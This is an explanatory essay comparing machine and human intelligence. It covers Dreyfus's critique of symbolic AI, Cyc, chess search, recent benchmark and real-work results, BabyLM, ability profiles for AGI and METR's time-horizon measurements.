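The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, thought Minsky was wrong to treat common sense as a list of facts at all. He argued that to recognise a chair, a person has to understand how it relates to tables, tired people and the shape of the human body. Each of those makes sense only as part of how people live. Nobody had shown that this background can be divided into separate items that a programmer could count.

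Even if a machine stored as much as a person, it would have to pick out the items that matter at a given moment. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, illustrates this with a children's story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak worked on. Two girls are shopping for Jack's birthday, and one decides on a kite. The other objects that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is Jack's old one.

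If a programmer added the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, it would need exceptions, because people are happy to have a second dollar bill, marble or cookie. Those exceptions would need exceptions too, because someone may already have too many marbles. It's also unclear where to file the rule, since it isn't really about birthdays, toys or shops.

Dreyfus thought giving a program more facts would not help, because the situation determines which facts count. In "The box was in the pen", "pen" normally means a playpen, since boxes don't fit inside fountain pens. But a character who whispers the same sentence in a spy film may well mean a fountain pen. A program could use a second set of rules to recognise the situation, but it would then need rules for applying those, and so on without end.

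Hubert Dreyfus made a separate argument about skill with his brother Stuart. Their paper *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes how adults learn to drive or play chess. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. With practice the driver listens to the engine, then learns which things to ignore, and eventually sees what to do. On this account, people start with rules and end with a great many particular cases, so a programmer who asks an expert for rules gets the rules a beginner would use.

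Dreyfus and Dreyfus's argument rests partly on how expertise feels to the expert, which is weak evidence about how it works. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, answered that experts still follow rules but do so automatically, as people do when they tie their shoelaces. Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that expert systems had reached useful competence in many fields but had not matched the best experts. That was a fair description of most expert systems but a poor prediction about computers in general, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

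The argument about skill weakens a memory estimate less than it first seems to. Dreyfus accepted that a grandmaster recognises thousands of patterns, and he suggested that children learn 10,000 typical cases of how water behaves. A trained response takes up memory just as a fact does. If water alone needs 10,000 cases, it would use up a tenth of Minsky's original allowance, so the objection could be a reason to raise the estimate. The argument about relevance does challenge the idea that enough storage is sufficient for ability, because a machine could store every necessary item and still be unable to select the right ones.

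### Minsky on retrieval

Minsky saw part of this problem in 1968. In the introduction that contains his estimate, he also admitted that nobody had a system for classifying knowledge that worked across many kinds of problem. He went ahead anyway because he thought the alternative was to look for a pure intelligence that needs no knowledge.

Minsky later proposed organising the store into "frames" in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. A frame holds what a person expects in a familiar kind of situation, such as presents at a birthday party, with default details that new information can replace. If a frame doesn't fit the facts, a retrieval network supplies another. Frames help with Jack's party, but Dreyfus used the kite to show their limits, since the rule about duplicates belongs to no particular frame.

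By 2005 Minsky thought it was perhaps more important to ask how people find what they know so quickly than how much they know. He suspected that people link each new item to the goals it might serve, the situations where it applies, its exceptions and side effects, the reliability of its source, and the people who are likely to know it too. In another article, he says that having so many links helps because a person can usually find an alternative when one process gets stuck.

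A rough calculation suggests that those links could take up most of memory. Pointing to one item among 36 million takes about 25 bits, so the 28 bits per item in Landauer's total leave room for a single link and little else. A dozen links per item would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ bits, eleven times Landauer's total. The links could need far fewer bits if most of them lead to a small number of common goals, because those goals could be given shorter codes. Still, an estimate based on what people can recall may leave out much of what makes the recalled items useful, as Landauer warned when he distinguished what people remember from their underlying capacities.

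### Cyc

Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write common sense down by hand in a logical language, is the nearest thing to an experiment on Minsky's claim. Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start it in 1984 and spent forty years on it. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) recounts that in the 1980s a computer program diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles, a story he loved because it showed how little common sense programs had.

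Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his staff entered. Nobody eats while asleep. You can normally see a person's nose but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Encyclopaedias leave such things out because every reader knows them, so Lenat's staff could not copy them from books.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The project went far beyond his plan:

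| Estimate or stage | Rules, assertions or items |
|---|---|
| Minsky, 1968, for sensible everyday behaviour | 100,000 |
| Lenat's plan, 1986 | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| Minsky, 1968, for a very great intelligence | 1 million |
| Cyc in 1994 | about 1 million |
| Cyc in 2017 | about 24.5 million |
| Cyc's eventual size | about 30 million |
| Minsky, 2005 | a few dozen million |

*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year, at $6.70 each. In 1950, Turing supposed that sixty people might fill a machine's memory in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, a similar amount of labour.

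Cyc did learn to answer questions that earlier programs could not. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it could use the facts that Isaac Newton is dead, that a dropped apple falls, and that nobody can throw an apple into space. Lenat spoke then of Cyc's "doneness" and thought that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge, in fields such as finance and oncology. A company called Lucid was bringing Cyc to market and developing a personal assistant that used Cyc's general knowledge.

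But Lenat had expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would go on learning by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. Liu concludes that this never happened, although Lenat repeatedly predicted it. By number of items, Cyc passed Minsky's figure for a very great intelligence some time after 1994 and roughly reached his much larger figure by the end. At 100 bits per assertion, it also held about three times Landauer's total.

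The number of assertions in Cyc is only a rough guide to what it knew, because its engineers tried to keep that number small. Stating that each of a billion people and animals is different from every other would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ separate facts, but a general rule lets the program work out any of them when needed. A store of 30 million assertions can therefore yield vastly more than 30 million conclusions, while another system with the same number might yield few beyond the assertions themselves.

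Minsky could fairly have said that Cyc's knowledge wasn't properly organised. This is probably true, and it makes the claim defensible but useless for forecasting. If a million items are enough only when organised in the right way, a forecaster needs to know when people will find that way, and can't infer this from the number of items.

### How far language models answer Dreyfus

Any current language model can work out which kite goes back to the shop without being given a rule about duplicate presents or the exceptions for marbles and cookies. It learns from enormous amounts of text which considerations matter in which settings, the ability Dreyfus thought a computer would lack.

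He argued, roughly, that a digital computer had to lack this ability because it must work in steps from data whose meaning is fixed in advance. People interpret the words and the situation at the same time, using each to make sense of the other. A computer would have to settle the context before it could interpret the words, but it can't settle the context without understanding the words.

Dreyfus was right that interpreting words and interpreting their setting depend on each other, but a computer can refine both in small steps. Language models start with a fixed code for each token, then revise their representation of each token in light of the text around it, repeating this through dozens of layers. A partial interpretation of either the words or the setting improves the other, so neither has to be complete before the other begins.

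In his 1998 lecture, he thought it highly unlikely that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2000, Turing's date, and he was right. Jones and Bergen's result came a quarter of a century later. Minsky's 2005 forecast was less accurate. He expected that very large neural networks would never develop "much cleverness", because they represent all their knowledge as numbers.

Dreyfus's defenders still have a good case. He mainly attacked the idea that researchers could build intelligence by writing down facts and rules, and the systems that succeeded don't work like that. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained learned from billions of examples and has no list of principles, which fits his account of expertise quite well. But the network fits badly with Dreyfus and Dreyfus's claim that learners become proficient only if they are emotionally involved and feel their successes and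 failures, because it reached a grandmaster's rating in blitz with nothing at stake.

A defender of Dreyfus could also argue that text is the easy part. Dreyfus described common sense as knowing how to do things rather than knowing facts about them, and said children acquire it by splashing about in water. A model that writes well about water may be of little use in a kitchen. This position is reasonable but narrower than his original one, which also held that computers could not understand ordinary language. Any remaining evidence for it has to come from what models do when nobody has set out the task as a question.

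### Fewer patterns and more positions

In his 1988 address, Reddy gave a simpler counterexample to the claim that equal ability requires equal storage, a machine that does the job with much less. A chess master knows about 50,000 patterns and rarely examines more than 200 positions before a move. Hitech, a chess program from Carnegie Mellon University, had fewer than 200 rules but examined about 20 million positions.

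Looking further ahead can replace knowledge, as some arithmetic shows. A typical middle-game position offers about 35 legal moves, so a player who considered every line six half-moves deep (three turns for each side) would face 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. Now suppose a master can use familiar patterns to see at a glance which two moves in each position deserve attention. The master then examines only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 positions, well within Reddy's 200.

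A program without those patterns can't narrow the choice as sharply, but once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it always tried the best moves first, this would cut the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000, and 20 million positions would be enough to look eight half-moves ahead. In practice no program orders its moves that well, and the few rules this one has are there partly to improve the ordering.

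Hitech had about 1/250 as many items of knowledge as a master and examined 100,000 times as many positions. If the trade-off were constant between those two points, each halving of knowledge would require roughly four times as much search. Two points can't establish a rate, and a programmer's rule may contain more than a player's pattern. But the comparison does show that playing chess well doesn't require 50,000 patterns, even if that is how people do it.

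Without knowledge, however, a program can search only to a limited depth, because each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions. In a game with several times as many legal moves, such as Go, the same 20 million positions would cover far less. The most successful programs combine knowledge with search, as AlphaZero did by pairing a fairly small network with a search.

Some facts also can't be found by internal search, however long a machine runs. A program can work out that a chess move loses a rook, but it has to be told when a university was founded or look it up. A model with internet access can do this easily, so it needs access to such facts but may not need to store them. Much the same is true of a person who can use a library.

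A machine that can look things up presumably still needs enough stored knowledge to know what to search for, where to look and when to stop. Nobody has measured how much that is, and there's no reason to expect it to match the total in a human memory.

### Exam questions and paid work

If a large store of knowledge were enough for general ability, a model that did well on the hardest academic questions should do about as well at ordinary professional work. Recent results allow this comparison within one model, so differences in size and training between models do not affect it.

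Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. No human expert knows all of those fields, so the model's range is already well beyond one person's.

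The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%.

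The 74.2% exam score and the 41.3% project score measure success in different units, so the gap between them isn't direct evidence that knowledge and competence are different things. An exam question is a single problem with a short answer, while a project succeeds only if all of its parts are good enough. If a project had three independent parts and the model got each right 74.2% of the time, it would complete 0.742³, or about 41%, of projects. The match with the actual score is a coincidence, since real projects have more parts and the parts aren't independent. But the calculation shows that an accumulation of ordinary errors could produce a gap this large, even if the model isn't missing any special ability.

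Epoch AI's staff studied what goes wrong by giving models tasks from the staff's own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye also explain why benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work. Benchmark designers usually aim to distinguish new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

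In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

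Few of the faults Hong describes look like ignorance. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Picking out the key findings is Dreyfus's problem of relevance, at a much higher level than in the kite story. Models can now easily tell what is relevant in a paragraph, but they still get it wrong in a research project.

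This gives Dreyfus some support, though the best average is already 82%.

 

Size doesn't explain these differences well either. The size needed for a given benchmark score halves every three and a half months, so a new model scores as well as a year-old model about eleven times its size. Yet Li found that new models know no more obscure facts than older models of the same size.

### A model that has read nothing after 1911

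An ordinary exam can't show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. If a model derives general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, it may be repeating one of the thousands of textbooks it was trained on. To avoid this problem, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, calls this the Einstein Test.

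Morris and colleagues measured a network's capacity with random data, so that reasoning could not help. Hassabis would instead keep general relativity out of the model's memory but leave in the ideas and evidence that led to it, so that the model would have to work the theory out by reasoning. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory.

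*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that Hassabis also proposed a harder version in February 2026, which would stop the training data at 1901 and ask for Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. The article also reports his view that high scores on fixed benchmarks show improvement at narrow tasks but not general intelligence.

*Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), predicts that current AI would fail. It argues that special relativity did not develop from existing knowledge, because Einstein had to give up absolute time, an assumption on which physicists had built everything else. A language model's judgments of what is reasonable come from its training text. The model might notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of light, but it would try to resolve it within the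 old framework. It would also struggle to tell a promising odd hypothesis from a worthless one, and would not be motivated to pursue the question on its own.

The argument about absolute time is weaker than it looks, because a model trained on the physics of 1901 would have had published criticism of the idea in its training data. Ernst Mach attacked it in 1883, and Henri Poincaré questioned in 1898 whether two distant events can be simultaneous in any absolute sense. The difficulty of choosing among odd hypotheses is a better argument, and it resembles the weakness in judgement that Hong found.

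A pass would be strong evidence of discovery, provided no later text had entered the training data through a misdated book or a modern editor's footnote. The experimenters would also have to word their questions carefully, because asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time would give away most of the answer.

If a model trained only on text from before 1911 failed to find general relativity, that would prove much less than a success would. Far less text survives from that period than a current model reads in training, so the model might fail because it had too little practice in reasoning. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, so a machine could have human-level ability and still fail the test.

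### Proofs nobody had written down

Open problems in mathematics allow a version of the same test without training a special model. If nobody has proved a statement, no training text contains the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce within ten days in November 2026, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years) and proofs that separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory. A 16-year-old high school student solved some combinatorial conjectures by running her own AI pipeline from a laptop.

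Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, solved two open problems in black hole physics. They also took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. The Fermat result is weaker evidence of discovery because mathematicians had published a proof in the 1990s, but the model had to supply a great many small steps that the published proof left out.

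These results are hard to explain if a language model only stores facts. The model may well have remembered every technique in a proof, but the combination was new. It could not have stored all the possible combinations in advance. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and even Kurzweil's 10¹³ bits could not hold a noticeable fraction of them.

Proofs are also unusually well suited to search because a computer can check each step. A system can try huge numbers of approaches and discard the failures, much as Hitech discarded bad moves. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the success came from better knowledge and how much from more attempts. Epoch AI's research tasks have no such checker. A model that stops at its first draft gets no signal that the draft has missed the main finding and has to rely on its own judgement, which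 Hong found to be biased in its own favour.

In November, human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results, according to VentureBeat. Choosing a problem and a first approach greatly narrows the search, much as a chess master's knowledge of patterns narrows 35 possible moves to two. A fair comparison of machine and human ability would have to count that contribution, which can't be measured by the size of the machine's memory.

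## Yardsticks based on learning, range of abilities and working time

Forecasters now usually compare machines with people by how much experience each needs to learn something, which mental abilities each has, or how long a machine's tasks would take a skilled person, rather than starting from the number of bits a person stores. Researchers can observe learning, abilities and working time in people more directly than the contents of memory, but they still have to decide which people to measure and what to count.

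### How many words a child needs

Learning efficiency is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of experience. For language, the usual human yardstick is the number of words a child hears, commonly estimated at 2 to 7 million a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12.

Developers typically train current language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026). Meta, for example, trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is over 100,000 times as many words as a child at the top of the range hears in 12 years.

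The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model's text covers law, chemistry and programming, which no 12-year-old knows. Someone who read for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute, from birth to the age of 20, would read about 1.75 billion words. The model was trained on as much text as 6,400 such people would read. It also stores more facts than any one of them would remember, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining gap is inefficiency.

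The gap is far smaller when measured in computation. Training the model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 67 times the middle estimate for a human childhood in Cotra's lifetime anchor, but within the upper estimate. Children may need few words partly because their brains process each one so much.

### BabyLM

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) limit training text to 100 million words in the 2026 "Strict" track and 10 million in "Strict-Small". They also add a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition for Chinese that began the same year.

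In the first round, the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and comprehension of short texts. One of them, BLiMP, gives a model two nearly identical sentences and checks whether it finds the grammatical one more probable. A model can evidently learn a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. Those words contain so little medicine or programming that nobody expects a model to learn either subject from them.

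The organisers of the 2025 round ranked entries separately for performance on language tasks and for resemblance to people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that a system by Edman and Fraser won Strict-Small on language tasks. It learned by guessing hidden words in a text, and the training procedure changed which words it hid as the model improved. Other strong entries combined this with the more usual method of predicting the next word.

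These models are efficient only in the amount of distinct text they need. The standard rules set no limit on computation and allow ten passes through the text, so a model in the Strict track can process a billion words. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

### What else belongs in the human total

The comparison can reverse when it includes the rest of a child's experience as well as the words they hear. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits a second. A child who is awake for 13 hours a day has about 205 million waking seconds by the age of 12, enough for 3.3 × 10¹⁷ bits to pass through that eye. LLaMa-3.1-405B's 15 trillion tokens, at 17 bits each, are about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received over a thousand times as much data as the model.

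Most of that visual data is repetitive, however, and children don't need it to learn to talk, since those blind from birth normally become fluent speakers. In BabyLM's 2024 round, no entry in the track for models trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models. That may only mean that researchers don't yet know how to use pictures well in training.

Evolution is harder to account for. A language model starts with random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, so a child can inherit at most about 6 billion bits, and much of the genome has little to do with the brain. Evolution therefore can't have supplied as much information as trillions of words contain, but it may have supplied a very good way of learning.

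If the human total includes evolution's trial and error, the machine's total should arguably include decades of AI research, with all its failed training runs. For a forecaster estimating how much text the next model will need, it makes more sense to leave out both.

The importance of built-in structure also limits what BabyLM can show about children. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model learns from so little text, its behaviour mostly reflects its design, training procedure and starting parameters. A winning entry would then be evidence about how children learn only if there were independent reasons to think the brain has a similar design. This matters less to a forecaster, who mainly wants to know what machines can do with little data.

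Experience also includes practice. Children speak, ask questions and notice when nobody understands them, while a model in its main phase of training only predicts text that other people wrote. Models can also learn from practice, however. BabyLM has included a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, and commercial developers let models attempt huge numbers of problems and reward them for success. The totals for children and models should therefore both include practice, but there is no obvious unit for comparing an hour of play with a million attempts at programming problems.

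### Whether a small memory helps people generalise

Memory limits may partly explain why children learn from so little. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can't hold as much in mind. An adult may remember a whole phrase, while a child who retains only pieces of it is more likely to notice which pieces recur in other phrases.

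Jeffrey Elman reported support for this idea in 1993. He trained a small neural network on sentences with embedded clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when he first wiped its memory every few words and then gradually lengthened the interval. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments in 1999 but found that networks generally learned as well or better with full memory from the beginning.

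More recent support comes from Morris and colleagues, whose networks got better at predicting new text only once they had no room left to store separate passages. The man with the extraordinary memory whom Luria studied also fits the argument, since he had trouble with metaphors and with recognising faces, which looked different to him whenever their expression changed. But he was only one man, and his difficulties may have had other causes.

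There is a good deal of evidence against this. Larger language models usually learn more from the same text than smaller ones do, although they have more room to memorise it. It's also doubtful that people are short of long-term storage. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and a life has 1.5 billion waking seconds, there are about 67,000 synapses for each second. If a limit does help children, it is more likely to be on short-term memory or on how fast they can store things.

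If Newport is right, forecasters can't assume that more memory always brings a machine closer to human ability, because a machine that remembered everything might be less likely to learn general rules.

### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures which abilities a machine has rather than how efficiently it learns. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and scores each model from 0 to 100%.

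Hendrycks and his co-authors took their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed it by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. People who know many words, for example, also tend to know many facts, so the theory puts vocabulary and general knowledge under one broad ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the version by Kevin McGrew, one of the co-authors, has a single general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones below those.

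Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and arranged the rest into ten areas worth 10% each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
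| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for long-term memory storage are directly relevant to forecasts like Kurzweil's. Hendrycks and colleagues define this ability as acquiring and keeping new information from recent experience. They would test, for instance, whether a model later remembers the gist of a story or sticks to a user's corrections without a reminder. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the scores down further and gives both models 0 on every part of this ability.

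A model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. Anything a user tells it afterwards is only in the context window, and is gone in the next conversation unless another program saves it. GPT-5 therefore had an enormous long-term memory in Kurzweil's sense but could not add to it. An estimate of how much a person has stored doesn't test the ability to store more, because people who have stored a lot can always do so.

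Both models also got 4% for retrieval, all of it for producing ideas and words fluently. They scored nothing for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two totals, 27% and 57%. OpenAI released the two models about 29 months apart, so the score rose by roughly one percentage point a month. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029, though two points are weak evidence of a trend at best, and the score for memory storage hadn't risen. That score might stay at 0 for years or jump as soon as someone finds a way to let models keep learning.

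### Weights and pass marks

The theory is well established, but it doesn't determine the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the theory without machines in mind, and that Hendrycks and colleagues later chose the tests for AI, the weights and the pass mark.

One such choice was to split long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in McGrew's list, into two. With one combined category and nine equal weights, GPT-5's total would be 61% instead of 57%, and GPT-4's would be 28% instead of 27%. The effect is small here but would be larger for a model with a more uneven profile.

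Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the more serious objection that equal weights let a model make up for a total lack of one ability with strength in another. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points from the two together, although Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* addresses this with averages that penalise weak areas. Under a strict geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5's total would be 0 because one of its scores is 0.

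That seems too harsh as a measure of progress, since GPT-4 would get the same 0. A geometric mean is useful for checking whether any ability is missing entirely, but an ordinary average shows how far models have come.

The pass mark is also demanding for a standard based on an educated adult, as many university graduates would score well below 100%. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Other parts of the test cover calculus and keeping a musical beat.

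Google DeepMind's researchers propose measuring people instead of describing an ideal one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) base their list of abilities on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* sets out the procedure:

1. Test an AI system on a broad range of tasks for each ability, using questions that have been kept out of its training data.
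2. Give the same tasks to a sample of adults who represent the population.
3. Find where the system falls within the range of human scores for each ability.

The result is a statement such as "better than 80% of adults at this and worse than 90% at that", which is easier to interpret than a percentage of a checklist. The statement also specifies which people the AI is compared with. Google invited outside researchers to design tests for five of the abilities, so the framework is still mainly a plan for collecting scores.

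### Whether human categories fit machines

A more basic objection is that the categories may not suit machines. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, and machines may differ from one another, and from people, in other ways.

Among cars, for example, a powerful engine usually goes with a high top speed, so a researcher who had studied only cars might treat power and speed as one quality. A tractor has a powerful engine but a low top speed, so this category would mislead the researcher about tractors even though it describes cars correctly.

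A test that is informative about people can be less informative about language models. The number of digits a person can repeat is a useful measure of short-term memory because it varies between people and correlates with their other abilities. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even small models repeated 20 digits without error, but this was little help in predicting whether they could keep track of a long project.

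Factor analysis can also miss an ability that everybody has. If all healthy adults can remember what they did this morning, their scores don't vary, so no factor appears. These are the abilities a machine is most likely to lack without anyone thinking to test for them.

The best reply is that Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a machine can do what an educated adult can. A list of human abilities is a sensible way to check for gaps, even if it doesn't explain how machines work. The researchers also test narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one doesn't mask a weakness in another. This supports the profile of separate scores better than the total. If a machine's abilities don't rise and fall together as a person's do, a total of 57% gives little idea of what it will be able to do in a job.

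### How METR measures working time

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, avoids the question of categories by measuring tasks. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a program, took people a few seconds. Finding a fact on Wikipedia took a minute, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a financial testing program run 30 times as fast took eight hours.

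The calculation has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. Its length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the results.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

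chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives about 0.6 as the average value of β. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks about a fifth as long, or 24 minutes. That agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

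The horizon expresses the difficulty of the work as the time a human needs for it, which is usually several times longer than the model takes. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

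### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days over that period. In a January 2026 revision with more tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days.

By then, few tasks were still hard for the best models. Cotra, who has since joined METR, describes this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to distinguish a model with a 12-hour horizon from one with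 a 50-hour horizon.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the main result is that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, models have reached the top of Cotra's range.

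A horizon becomes a date in the same way as an amount of memory does:

time until the target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 40), or 2.06, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 7.4 months, so the horizon would reach a month in about July 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

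### Whose time counts

The human times are less reliable than the word "measured" suggests. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. Even so, only 286 of 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. Task lengths are based only on successful attempts, so they leave out nearly half of the attempts at these longer tasks.

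Many tasks also have no usable measurement of how long humans take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks. The share is much larger for the long tasks that now matter most. Only 5 of 31 long tasks in the January revision had measured times, and most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

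*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR hired were consistently slower or faster than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. That equals only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

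If METR gave its harder tasks to better people, long tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical expert, which could affect the trend as well. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether it did.

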